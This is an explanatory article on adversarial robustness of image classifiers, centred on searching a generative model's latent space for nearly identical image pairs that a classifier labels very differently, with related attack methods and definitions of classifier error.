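# Nearly identical images from a generative model that a classifier labels very differently

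## Background: classifier confidence, decision boundaries and generators

An image classifier can label one face "male" and another "female", each with near certainty, even though the two images look almost identical to a person. Both images come from a generator, a neural network that turns a short list of numbers, the latent code, into a picture. Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, describe a search for such pairs. It adjusts two latent codes at once until the two pictures look nearly identical but the classifier's outputs differ widely. They call it the "overpowered attack" because the attacker may choose both images and does not have to start from a given one.

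The better-known way to fool a classifier is to add a faint, carefully computed pattern to a real photograph. In a close pair, a generator makes both images, so there is no original photograph, no added pattern, and no label that anyone has checked. Interpreting the finding requires a measure of how far apart two images are, a similar measure for two classifier outputs, and some idea of which images a generator can make.

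### Scores, confidence and decision boundaries

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, known as a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $s_1, \dots, s_L$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

With two classes, the first class gets probability $1/(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is the first class's logit minus the second's. This probability is 50% when $d$ is 0, 88% when $d$ is 2, and 99% when $d$ is 4.6. Going from 99% "male" to 99% "female" therefore changes $d$ by about 9.2.

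A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to the class it chooses. The softmax formula does not guarantee that this probability matches how often the classifier is right. A classifier is calibrated if the two match, so that 90% of the labels it gives with 90% confidence are correct.

Training adjusts the network's parameters, written $\theta$, to lower a loss on labelled examples. Labels are usually one-hot, with probability 1 on the right class and 0 on all others. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which for a one-hot label is $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the right class. The loss is 4.6 when that probability is 1%, 0.69 at 50%, 0.11 at 90% and 0.01 at 99%. It approaches zero only as the probability approaches 1, so with a one-hot label, raising the right class's logit further above the others lowers the loss even for a face that people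 would hesitate over. A soft label splits the probability between classes, say 0.6 on one and 0.4 on the other, and the loss is then lowest when the network outputs those same probabilities.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the classifier's most probable class changes. With two classes, the logits are equal there and the confidence is 50%. An image at or near the boundary is called a boundary image. The outputs of these networks vary continuously with the pixels, so gradually blending the first image of a close pair into the second must produce an image with exactly 50% confidence. If confidence is high at both ends of such a short path, the probability changes very steeply somewhere in between.

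Jalal and colleagues measure the distance between two outputs with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For probabilities $P$ on the first image and $Q$ on the second, it is

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are equal and has no upper limit. A few two-class cases give a feel for the scale:

| First image (male / female) | Second image (male / female) | KL divergence | Same label? |
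|---|---|---|---|
| 99% / 1% | 1% / 99% | 4.50 | no |
| 60% / 40% | 40% / 60% | 0.08 | no |
| 99% / 1% | 90% / 10% | 0.07 | yes |

The second and third cases have nearly the same divergence, although the label changes in only one of them. An average KL divergence therefore doesn't show how often the label changes, so it needs to be reported with the flip rate, the share of valid pairs whose two images get different labels. The divergence also depends on the order of the two images. It is 0.64 from 99/1 to 50/50 and 1.61 in the opposite direction. When $P$ is a one-hot label and $Q$ is the network's output, the KL divergence equals the cross-entropy loss.

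### Small changes to a real image

An image with $n$ pixel values is a point in an $n$-dimensional space, and papers on this subject often use two measures of distance in that space. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared pixel differences. The L-infinity distance, or max norm, is the largest single pixel difference. A handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of 28 by 28 greyscale images, has 784 pixel values between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Changing every pixel by 0.05 gives an L-infinity distance of 0.05 and an L2 distance of 1.4. Turning one black pixel white gives a distance of 1 on both measures, which makes it the smaller change in L2 but twenty times larger in L-infinity. Neither distance directly measures what a person would notice.

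Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made ordinary adversarial examples with a single step. They computed the gradient of the loss $J$ with respect to the pixels, which gives for each pixel the direction of change that raises the loss, and then moved every pixel by the same small amount $\varepsilon$ in that direction:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

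This is the fast gradient sign method. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces their example of a panda photograph that a network labels "gibbon" after the change. The $\varepsilon$ was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. On MNIST digits, with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.25, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered images with an average confidence of 97.6%, although people could still read the digits.

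Goodfellow and colleagues argue that many tiny changes add up. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, changing every input by $\varepsilon$, each in the direction that pushes the score the same way, moves the score by $\varepsilon m n$. If $m$ is 0.05 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.25, the score for a 784-pixel digit moves by 9.8, enough to take a two-class model from 99% confidence in one class to 99% in the other. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically move the score by about 0.35. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough to linear for small changes to add up in the same way.

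Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. It often starts at a random point near the real image. It then takes small steps that raise the loss, and if a step goes beyond the permitted distance, it moves back to the nearest permitted point. This move back is the "projection" in the name, and it doesn't involve a generator. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* describes PGD as the stronger attack produced by repeating the single-step method, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) reports that several small steps give better results than one large one. In their MNIST training, Jalal and colleagues used 40 steps of length 0.075 within an L2 distance of 1.5. The steps total 3.0, just enough to cross the permitted region from one side to the other.

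Adversarial training uses such attacks to train the classifier. It sets up a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; \mathcal{L}\big(y_i,\, C_\theta(x_i + \delta)\big)$$

The inner maximisation searches for the change $\delta$ to each training image $x_i$ that most increases the loss of the current classifier $C_\theta$, and the outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images. Each altered image keeps the label $y_i$ of its original, because the change is assumed to be too small to alter the correct label.

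Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on an equal mix of ordinary loss and loss on single-step attacks. Its error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size barely helped (the two variants they tried had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% on the attacks), so the improvement came from the worst-case search. But the retrained network still had an average confidence of 81.4% on the attacked digits it misclassified.

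Standard adversarial training today uses PGD for the inner maximisation. Retraining on close pairs keeps the min-max form, with the pair search as the inner maximisation, which is why *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls the formulation analogous to the PGD defence.

### Generators and their range

A generator is a function $G$ that maps $k$ numbers, called the latent code, to $n$ pixel values, with $k$ usually far smaller than $n$. In the 2017 version of their paper, Jalal and colleagues used 20 latent numbers for a 784-pixel digit and 128 for a 64 by 64 colour face. With three colour values per pixel, the face has 12,288 values, 96 times as many as its latent code. Dimakis, one of the co-authors, calls this "differentiable compression" in his lecture slides, *Deep Generative models for Inverse Problems*. "Differentiable" means that one can compute how each pixel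 responds to a small change in the latent code, so gradient methods like those above can adjust the code while the generator's weights stay fixed.

One of several ways to train a generator is in a generative adversarial network (GAN), where a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell training images from generated ones while the generator learns to make images that the discriminator misclassifies. Grosse's *CSC321 Lecture 22* describes a procedure in which each round uses one batch of real images and one of generated images, and the generator's updates lower the log-probability that the discriminator is correct. The discriminator is not needed here after training.

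A variational autoencoder (VAE) also consists of two networks, but they are trained toward a shared objective. An encoder compresses an image into a latent code, and a decoder, which serves as the generator, rebuilds the image from the code. Training makes the two networks roughly inverse to each other and keeps the codes close to a standard normal (bell-curve) distribution, so that a code drawn at random from that distribution usually decodes into a plausible image.

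Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it gradually. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021) shows samples made in 250 steps, and others made in 25 with a faster sampling method called DDIM. In a diffusion model that works directly on pixels, the starting noise is the latent code and has as many values as the picture. A gradient also has to pass back through every step. Searching over codes therefore takes more computation than it does with a GAN or a VAE.

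The range of a generator is the set of all images it can produce. It stands in for the set of natural images, which nobody can specify exactly. Nearly every point in pixel space looks like static. Researchers commonly assume that natural images occupy a thin, low-dimensional part of the space, called the data manifold. The range of a generator with 20 latent numbers is a surface of at most 20 dimensions, which training has moved towards that manifold. Jalal and colleagues point out that searching over arbitrary pairs of pixel arrays would be meaningless, since it would mostly find garbage. Restricting the search to the range removes the garbage and leaves far fewer numbers to adjust.

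Ordinary adversarial examples tend to lie off the data manifold. On one slide, Dimakis shows a photograph of a colleague in which a slight change to the pixels raises a classifier's probability of "cat" from 0.01 to 0.998, and writes that the changed picture has "left the manifold of natural images". *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) reaches the same conclusion. It also shows that there are on-manifold adversarial examples, which are misclassified images that stay on the data manifold and keep their true label, and that one can compute them from an approximation of the manifold.

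A generator is an imperfect stand-in for the set of real images, because it can fail to produce some of them and can produce images that no camera would record. Classifiers can be sensitive to the difference between real and generated images. *Ensembling with Deep Generative Views* (2021) found that training a classifier on generated images often improved its results on them, and attributes this to a gap between real images and their generated counterparts. Jalal and colleagues name the need for a good generator as the main limitation of their approach. Researchers still use the general idea, however. *Enhancing the Adversarial Robustness via Manifold Projection* trains an autoencoder on normal images and uses it to pull adversarial examples back towards them.

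### The two versions of the paper

Andrew Ilyas, Ajil Jalal, Eirini Asteri, Constantinos Daskalakis and Alexandros Dimakis released the first version of the paper in December 2017. It proposed defending a classifier with a filter that replaces each input with the nearest image found in the generator's range, a step known as projection. The classifier then labels that image. Dimakis traces the idea to earlier work in which the group ran gradient descent on latent codes and so never left the range, which suggested that the range held no adversarial examples. The range did contain some, and the 2017 version reported the close pairs as a weakness that the filter did not remove. It proposed retraining the classifier on them. Dimakis notes that Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa had independently proposed the same kind of filter, and that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had independently found adversarial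 examples in the range.

The July 2019 version lists Jalal first, with Ilyas as an equal contributor, and no longer lists Asteri. It still describes the filter, but only in order to break it, and a footnote calls it "a prop to develop our attack". The pair search and the retraining became the paper's two main contributions.

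## Searching a generator's range for close pairs

The pair search leaves the classifier $C$ and the generator $G$ fixed and adjusts two latent codes, $z$ and $z'$. Jalal and colleagues pose it as a constrained maximisation:

$$\max_{z,\,z'} \; \|C(G(z)) - C(G(z'))\|_2^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \|G(z) - G(z')\|_2^2 \le \tau^2$$

Here $C(\cdot)$ is the list of class probabilities and $\tau$ is the largest distance allowed between the two images. With two classes, if the first image gets probability $p$ of "male" and the second gets $q$, the objective equals $2(p-q)^2$. It is 1.92 for a pair at 99% and 1%, 0.08 for a pair at 60% and 40%, and never more than 2. The KL divergence has no upper limit. Moving a pair from 99% and 1% to 99.9% and 0.1% raises the divergence from 4.50 to 6.89 but the objective only from 1.92 to 1.99, so pushing confidence beyond 99% improves the objective very little.

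The objective doesn't use labels, so the search doesn't indicate which of the two outputs is right. It also doesn't require the predicted class to change. A pair with "male" probabilities of 99% and 51% scores 0.46, although the classifier calls both faces "male".

### Deriving the distance limit

The limit $\tau$ comes from the projection filter. When an attacker moves a real photograph $x$ by a distance of at most $\varepsilon$ to get $x'$, the filter turns the two images into $G(z)$ and $G(z')$. If the attack succeeds, the classifier's outputs on $G(z)$ and $G(z')$ differ widely. To cover every such attack, a search must allow pairs as far apart as $G(z)$ and $G(z')$ can be, so an upper bound on that distance gives $\tau$.

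By the triangle inequality, the direct distance from $G(z)$ to $G(z')$ is no longer than the detour through $x$ and $x'$:

$$\|G(z)-G(z')\| \;\le\; \|G(z)-x\| + \|x-x'\| + \|x'-G(z')\|$$

Suppose both $x$ and $x'$ lie within $\eta$ of the range, which the filter can enforce by rejecting any input further away. The first and last terms are then at most $\eta$ and the middle one is at most $\varepsilon$, so their sum is at most $2\eta + \varepsilon$.

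If the filter rejects nothing, only the real photograph $x$ has to lie within $\eta$ of the range, and the altered copy $x'$ may lie further out. The copy is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, and $x$ is within $\eta$ of $G(z)$, so $G(z)$ is within $\eta + \varepsilon$ of $x'$. The filter picks the image in the range nearest to $x'$, so $G(z')$ is at least that close. The last term is therefore at most $\eta + \varepsilon$, which raises the limit to $2\eta + 2\varepsilon$. With $\eta = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the limit is 1.3 with rejection and 1.6 without.

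Every successful attack on the filter therefore yields a pair within the limit, but a pair within the limit need not come from any photograph. This makes the true maximum of the objective an upper bound on what a realistic attacker can do to the filter. A gradient search returns only the best pair it reaches, not the true maximum, so an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that there are no close pairs.

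The value of $\eta$ depends on how well the generator can rebuild real images. One can measure this by taking photographs held out of the generator's training, running gradient descent on the latent code to match each one as closely as possible, and recording the distance that remains. A suitable $\eta$ is just large enough to include nearly all of those distances. The derivation doesn't apply to many real photographs if $\eta$ is too small. Too large a value admits pairs that plainly show different things, such as a bearded face and a clean-shaven one, and the classifier may be right to label them differently. With a poor generator, no value avoids both problems, because an $\eta$ large enough for nearly all the real photographs also admits visibly different pairs.

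### Turning the limit into a penalty

Gradient methods work most easily without hard constraints, so Jalal and colleagues move the constraint into the objective with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, a number that sets the price of exceeding the limit:

$$\min_{\lambda \le 0} \; \max_{z,\,z'} \; \|C(G(z)) - C(G(z'))\|_2^2 + \lambda\left(\|G(z)-G(z')\|_2^2 - \tau^2\right)$$

The formula describes a game in which one player chooses the codes to make the total high and the other chooses $\lambda$ to make it low. If the images are too far apart, the bracket is positive, and the second player can push the total towards minus infinity by making $\lambda$ more and more negative. If the images are within the limit, the bracket is negative or zero, so the second player's best choice is $\lambda = 0$, and the total is just the difference between the outputs.

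The search alternates between the two players:

1. Generate both images, run the classifier on them, and compute the difference in outputs, $\Delta C = C(G(z)) - C(G(z'))$, and the difference in pixels, $\Delta x = G(z) - G(z')$.
2. Move each code a small step uphill. For $z$, the direction is $2J_G^\top\left(J_C^\top \Delta C + \lambda\, \Delta x\right)$, where the matrices $J_G$ and $J_C$ hold the slopes of the generator and the classifier. The first term pushes the outputs apart. The second pulls the images together, because $\lambda$ is negative.
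3. Update the multiplier by $\lambda \leftarrow \min\left(0,\; \lambda - \alpha(\|\Delta x\|_2^2 - \tau^2)\right)$, where $\alpha$ is its step size.

Suppose the squared distance exceeds the limit by 4. With $\lambda = -0.1$ the penalty is 0.4, which is still less than the almost 2 that a confident flip adds to the objective. With $\lambda = -1$ the penalty is 4, more than any flip can add, so the next steps bring the two images closer. Once the distance falls below the limit, $\lambda$ moves back towards zero and the outputs can separate again.

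Jalal, Ilyas and their co-authors used a much larger step for $\lambda$ than for the codes because the total is linear in $\lambda$. Its slope is the amount by which the squared distance exceeds the limit, so a large step carries little risk of overshooting. If $\lambda$ changed slowly, the codes could get stuck producing two quite different faces for a long time.

The two codes also have to start at different values, because if they are equal, both differences are zero and so is the gradient. The total has many separate peaks, so the result depends on where the search starts. The multiplier balances the two aims but doesn't block any step, so a pair can end slightly over the limit, and the final pairs have to be checked against it.

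### Close pairs of faces

The main experiment used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, cropped and shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. The generator was a BEGAN, a type of GAN, trained on the first 160,000 images. The classifier was a small network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers before its output. It correctly labelled 97% of ordinary test faces as male or female. Each search ran for 10,000 iterations.

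Jalal and colleagues set the squared distance limit to about 2.46, which averages 0.0002 for each of the 12,288 colour values in a face image. They scaled pixel values to run from −1 to 1, so the typical difference is the square root of 0.0002, or 0.014, which is about 1.8 grey levels out of 255. Nobody would notice such a difference if it were spread evenly across the picture. But the limit applies only to the total, so the whole difference can be concentrated in one small area. For example, 33 of the 4,096 pixels could change by 20 grey levels in all three colours, which could be a faint shadow on an upper lip.

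The validity check was looser than the nominal limit. It accepted any pair with a mean squared difference below 0.0005, which corresponds to 2.9 grey levels, or a distance about 1.6 times the limit. By that standard, 93% of the searches ended in a valid pair. The classifier labelled the two images differently in 57% of the valid pairs, so about 53% of all searches produced such a pair.

The mean KL divergence over the valid pairs was 2.47. In a pair whose two "male" probabilities add up to 100%, that would mean about 94% on one image and 6% on the other. But the mean also includes the 43% of pairs whose label didn't flip. If those had contributed nothing, the flipped pairs would have averaged 4.33, or nearly 99% against 1%. The unflipped pairs probably contributed something, and a few extreme pairs can raise the mean considerably, so the mean isn't enough to work out how many pairs had high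 confidence on both sides. The paper's randomly chosen examples do include such pairs.

The images differed slightly in recognizable features, such as heavier or lighter facial hair or wider eyes. Many of the faces combined features of both classes, and the 2017 version of the paper acknowledges that human observers often found them ambiguous. After a pixel attack adds a meaningless pattern to a photograph of a man, the photograph still obviously shows a man. The pair search, however, tends to find faces that people might label differently, so it is unclear whether either of the classifier's labels is a mistake.

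The experiment used a much tighter limit than the derivation requires. A squared limit of 2.46 means a distance of 1.57, and if this equals $2\eta + 2\varepsilon$, then $\eta$ and $\varepsilon$ total only 0.78, or less than one grey level per value. The same paper also tests single-step sign attacks that change every value by 0.05. Such an attack moves a face by 5.5, so $2\varepsilon$ alone would be 11. (The 2017 version used one symbol for both the filter's rejection threshold and the distance between the images, without the factor of two.) The tight limit strengthens the claim that the images in a pair are nearly identical, but a search within 1.57 doesn't cover every attack the bound was meant to cover. Raising the limit to 11 would cover more of them. It would also allow a change of 20 grey levels in two fifths of the pixels, and many of the resulting pairs would no longer be close in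 any useful sense.

### Starting from a real image

Other searches fix one image and look for a second. David Stutz, Matthias Hein and Bernt Schiele, in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, encode a labelled image $x$ as $z = \mathrm{enc}(x)$ and look for the shift $\zeta$ of the code that most increases the classifier's loss:

$$\max_{\zeta} \; \mathcal{L}\big(C(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),\, y\big) \quad \text{such that} \quad \|\zeta\|_\infty \le 0.3$$

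No number in the code may change by more than 0.3, and for learned generators each number must also stay between −2 and 2, where most of the training codes lay. Each class has its own generator, a VAE whose decoder is also trained to fool a discriminator. If the generator for "8" makes the shifted image, the correct label should still be "8". Unlike the pair search, this search therefore has a correct label to check the classifier's output against.

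The changes it found make sense to a person, such as an "8" that loses its tail or a pullover that loses its collar. Stutz and colleagues report that these images were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. Their search stops as soon as the predicted label changes, so it ends just past the decision boundary and doesn't look for high confidence on both sides. It also limits the distance between latent codes, while the pair search limits the distance between images. Stutz and colleagues consider latent distance more meaningful because it follows changes in content. But a small latent distance doesn't guarantee that two images look alike, because how much the image changes over that distance depends on the generator.

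Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, search without gradients. A second network, the inverter, estimates the latent code of a real image. The search draws 5,000 random codes within a small radius of that code, turns each into an image, and runs the classifier on them. If no label changes, the radius grows by 0.01 and the search draws another 5,000. Once some labels change, it keeps the image whose code is nearest to the estimated code. A variant that starts with a wide radius and shrinks it is about four times as fast.

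The method needs only the classifier's predictions, so it also works on models without gradients. Zhao and colleagues compared a random forest, in which five decision trees vote, with LeNet, an early convolutional network, on 100 MNIST digits. The random forest had a test accuracy of 90.45%, and its labels changed at a mean latent distance of 1.24. LeNet had an accuracy of 98.71%, and its labels changed at a mean distance of 1.61. Across 80 classifiers, higher accuracy also went with greater distance. The method is therefore useful for ranking classifiers without labelled test data.

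Random search is less suited to finding near-identical images. Random draws quickly become sparse as the number of latent dimensions grows, so they can easily miss the nearest label change. Zhao and colleagues searched from photographs of churches and towers, and some of the images they found differ plainly from the originals. One search turned a tree into a tower, and another turned a woman standing near the Eiffel Tower into a building. They acknowledge that large moves can change the true class.

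Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020), in *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, returned to gradient-based search. They ran PGD on the latent code, starting from both generated images and reconstructed real ones, and found changes that look smaller than those found by random sampling. Some of the changes in the earlier work were therefore large because of the search method, not the classifiers. They tested five classifiers on each of three image tasks, some with ordinary and some with adversarial training. Resistance to latent changes correlated with accuracy on clean images, but not with resistance to pixel attacks. However, when a classifier was robust to pixel attacks, the smallest latent change that fooled it produced an image further from the original, both in pixels and to the eye. Such a classifier may therefore still mislabel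 images in the generator's range, but the two images in a pair would tend to be less alike.

### Generating an error from scratch

The search in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, by Yang Song and colleagues, has no starting photograph and no second image. It uses a GAN that takes a class as well as a latent code, together with an auxiliary classifier trained alongside the GAN. To make, say, a woman's face that the target classifier calls male, it minimises a sum of three terms:

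$$-\ln C(y_{\text{target}} \mid G(z, y_{\text{source}})) \;+\; \lambda_1 R(z, z^0) \;-\; \lambda_2 \ln c(y_{\text{source}} \mid G(z, y_{\text{source}}))$$

The first term falls as the target classifier $C$ becomes more confident in the wrong class. The second keeps the code near a random starting point $z^0$, since otherwise every search might end at the same image. Its $R$ is the average amount by which the numbers in the code fall outside a small margin around $z^0$. The third term falls as the auxiliary classifier $c$ becomes more confident in the intended class, which makes it less likely that the face actually turns into a man's.

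Five crowd workers then labelled each image, and an image counted as a success only if the majority chose the intended class. Against a CelebA gender classifier with adversarial training, Song and colleagues succeeded with 91.1% of their images, while PGD on real photographs succeeded with 20.5%. They caution that the two rates are not directly comparable, because PGD had to stay within a small pixel distance of the original photo. The method can show that a classifier makes errors far from any test image, and adversarial training around real images did little to prevent them. But it doesn't show how abruptly the classifier's output changes, because it doesn't pair each image with a nearly identical one.

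Software testers use similar generators to look for images near a classifier's decision boundary. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024) searches the latent space of a style-based GAN for inputs on which two chosen classes are about equally probable. In this kind of GAN, different parts of the latent code control coarse and fine features. *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers* (2024) first identifies the style dimensions that affect the classifier most, then looks for the smallest change along one of them that turns a right answer into a wrong one. This shows which visual attribute caused the failure. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) uses evolutionary search to improve a population of latent codes, and one of its aims is to find varied failures.

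These searches and the pair search both look near the same boundary, but a boundary test succeeds when the classifier is uncertain, whereas the pair search succeeds when the classifier is confident about both images.

### Diffusion models

Diffusion models can produce convincing images in many more categories than the face generator of 2017. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) uses Stable Diffusion 1.5 to attack classifiers for ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 object classes. As the model removes the noise, the method steers the image towards content that belongs to two classes at once, instead of adjusting a finished latent code.

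At each step the diffusion network $\epsilon_\theta$ estimates the noise in the current image $x_t$, with or without a text prompt. Subtracting the estimate without a prompt from the estimate with one gives a direction towards images that fit the prompt. Let $v_y$ be the direction for the true class, such as "burger", and $v_{y\cap\tilde y}$ the direction for a prompt that names both classes, "banana and burger". The method combines them:

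$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t) + \omega(1-\mu)\, v_y + \mu\rho\, v_{y\cap\tilde y}$$

$\omega$ and $\rho$ set the strength of the two directions, and $\mu$, initially 0.2, sets how far the image moves towards the overlap of the classes. In the later steps, the method also uses the attacked classifier's gradient to push the image towards the wrong class. It averages the classifier's outputs over transformed copies of the image before computing that gradient, which weakens fine pixel patterns and favours visible features. If the finished image doesn't fool the classifier, the method increases $\mu$ and the strength of the push and tries again. Generating one image takes about 103 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

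Collins and colleagues compared this with plain classifier guidance, which uses the attacked classifier's gradient but not the prompt for both classes. They generated 2,000 images per setting. Each table cell gives the success rate on the attacked classifier, then the average over nine classifiers, including the attacked one.

| Attacked classifier | Plain guidance, random wrong class | Plain guidance, similar wrong class | NatADiff, random wrong class | NatADiff, similar wrong class |
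|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.6% / 39.0% | 99.9% / 45.7% | 96.9% / 56.8% | 99.3% / 68.2% |
| Inception-v3 | 99.6% / 41.7% | 99.9% / 44.8% | 97.9% / 55.2% | 99.4% / 67.4% |
| ViT-H | 92.6% / 40.7% | 98.7% / 42.8% | 98.5% / 73.2% | 99.6% / 69.7% |

Both methods nearly always fool the classifier they attack, but NatADiff's images fool other classifiers more often. That fits the intended mechanism, since different classifiers are more likely to rely on the same visible feature than to be sensitive to the same fine pixel pattern. An attack counts as successful if the predicted class differs from the prompted one, so an image that had really become a banana would also count. Mixing the two classes on purpose makes such images more likely.

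Plain guidance is the more interesting of the two for close pairs, because Collins and colleagues found that it produces images almost identical to those the diffusion model makes without guidance. They regard this as a defect, because they want errors like those that occur in ordinary use. But an unguided image and its guided version, which the classifier labels differently, are nearly a close pair. Collins and colleagues' explanation is that the diffusion model keeps the image near natural images while the classifier's gradient pulls it towards the nearest point where the label changes, which is usually very near for a classifier without adversarial training.

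Other diffusion-based searches start from a photograph. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) sorts diffusion attacks on image classifiers into four families, the first of which builds on DiffAttack. DiffAttack runs the sampling process backwards to find the noisy latent that would reproduce a given photograph, then adjusts that latent using the classifier's gradient and another term that preserves the picture's structure. In the tests by Collins and colleagues, DiffAttack fooled the attacked classifier on 73% to 93% of images. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) avoids most of the computation by adjusting only the compressed code of a diffusion model's VAE, without running the full sampling process. *BOOD* (2025) changes an image's internal features until the predicted class switches, then uses a diffusion model to generate an image from the changed features.

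None of these methods adjusts two codes at once while limiting the distance between the pictures. To work well with a diffusion model, the pair search would also have to keep the starting noise typical of the noise used in training. A deterministic sampler is nearly reversible, so it can be run backwards, and almost any picture, even static, has some starting noise that leads to it. With as many latent numbers as pixels, staying in the generator's range therefore excludes very little of pixel space, whereas with 128 latent numbers it excludes nearly all of it.

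### How a search can mislead

Some search results are invalid. In the CelebA experiment, 7% of the pairs failed even the looser distance check, and counting their label changes would have inflated the result. In searches that produce a single image, the usual fault is that the image doesn't show the intended class. Song and colleagues generated 1,000 images per digit against each of two MNIST classifiers with certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee against small pixel changes. By design, the classifiers labelled none of the images as the intended digit, so without a human check the attack would have appeared to succeed every time. Crowd workers accepted 87% and 89% of the images as the intended digit, but only 48% and 57% of the supposed "1"s.

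Artefacts of the generator are harder to count. An optimiser searches for codes where the classifier's output changes sharply. The generator may also work poorly at those codes, so the images found can be worse than its random samples. When crowd workers saw one of Song and colleagues' digits beside a real one, they identified the generated digit about 77% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Most of the on-manifold CelebA faces that Stutz and colleagues found are not very realistic, and one of their letters is an irregular "A" that the true set of letters doesn't contain. The highest average in the NatADiff results table, 73.2% for random wrong classes against ViT-H, comes with visible artefacts that Collins and colleagues say inflated it.

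The pair search can run into this problem because its formula limits the distance between the images but not the codes, which can drift to values that were rare in the generator's training. Stutz, Hein and Schiele keep each latent number between −2 and 2, and Song and colleagues penalise codes that move away from a random starting point. Image generators often use truncation, which pulls codes towards the average one, improving quality but reducing variety. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) studies how truncation affects a search for boundary images. A pair search could use any of these restrictions, though each would also exclude some unusual but legitimate faces.

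The constraint keeps the two images close to each other but not to any photograph, so even a flawless pair can lie in a part of the range where no real face falls. After the search, one can measure how far the images lie from real data. Stutz and colleagues took the 50 nearest neighbours of each adversarial image, used them to build a flat local approximation of the data manifold centred on the original test image, and computed the adversarial image's distance from it. Another option is to start both codes near the reconstruction of a real photograph and limit how far they may move. Each pair would then belong to a known photograph with a known label, but the search would miss any pair that lies further away.

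## Deciding whether a pair shows an error or an ambiguous image

A close pair shows a classifier error only if people would not judge the two images as differently as the classifier does.

### Two definitions of an error

In the 2017 version of their paper, Jalal and colleagues define an adversarial pair as two nearby images for which the classifier's outputs differ greatly, although a "reasonable person" would not judge them so differently. This definition doesn't need a correct label for either image.

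Definition 1 in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* does need one. It starts from an image $x$ with label $y$ and considers an altered version $\tilde x$. The altered image is an on-manifold adversarial example if

$$f(\tilde x) \neq y \quad \text{but} \quad p(y \mid \tilde x) > p(y' \mid \tilde x) \;\text{ for all } y' \neq y$$

Here $f(\tilde x)$ is the classifier's label, and $p(y \mid \tilde x)$ is the probability of $y$ under the true distribution of the data, roughly how often an image that looks like $\tilde x$ has label $y$. The original label must still be the most probable one, by any margin.

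Nobody knows the true distribution of faces, so Stutz and colleagues use their class-specific generators to approximate it. Their FONTS dataset consists of the letters "A" to "J" in 1,000 typefaces, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. The correct letter is known by construction, so they don't need an approximation there. A learned generator gives a weaker guarantee, because one trained only on men's faces can still produce a face that would be just as common among women.

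The two definitions can disagree about an ambiguous pair. Suppose the classifier gives the first face 99% "male" and the second 99% "female", while 55% of people would call the first face male and 47% would call the second male. Suppose also that these shares match the true probabilities. The KL divergence between the classifier's outputs is 4.50, while the divergence between people's answers is about 0.01, so the pair is an error by the reasonable-person definition.

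Under Definition 1, this pair does not show an error. The first face has the label "male", but the most probable label for the second is "female", so the true label has changed and the classifier is right about both faces. If 53% of people called the second face male instead of 47%, the same classifier output would count as an error under Definition 1, while the result under the other definition would barely change.

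The two definitions can also disagree about an unambiguous face. Suppose the classifier labels both images of an obviously male face "female" with 99% confidence. Its outputs don't differ, so there is no error under the reasonable-person definition. Under Definition 1, the altered image is an error, and it would count equally if the classifier were only 51% confident.

### Wrong labels and unjustified certainty

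This disagreement matters for the CelebA experiment because many of the generated faces were ambiguous to people too, and Jalal and colleagues report no study in which people rated them. The 57% of valid pairs whose label flipped is therefore not an error rate.

A classifier can choose the wrong label, or it can be far too certain of the label it chose. For an ambiguous face, only the second is an error. If 55% of people label a face "male" and 45% label it "female", either label is defensible, but 99% confidence in one of them is not. If the labels used for scoring follow the same split, an output of 99% "male" has an expected cross-entropy loss of 2.08, compared with 0.69 for an output of 55%.

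The charge of unjustified certainty can hold even if nobody knows the right probability for either face. Let $p$ and $p'$ be the classifier's probabilities of "male" for the two images, and $h$ and $h'$ the right ones. By the triangle inequality,

$$|p - h| + |p' - h'| \;\ge\; |p - p'| - |h - h'|$$

If the classifier outputs 99% for one image and 1% for the other, and the correct answers differ by at most 8 points, the two errors add up to at least 90 points, so at least one output is wrong by 45 points or more. This holds whether the faces are obviously male, obviously female or in between, because it depends only on the correct answer changing little from one image to the other.

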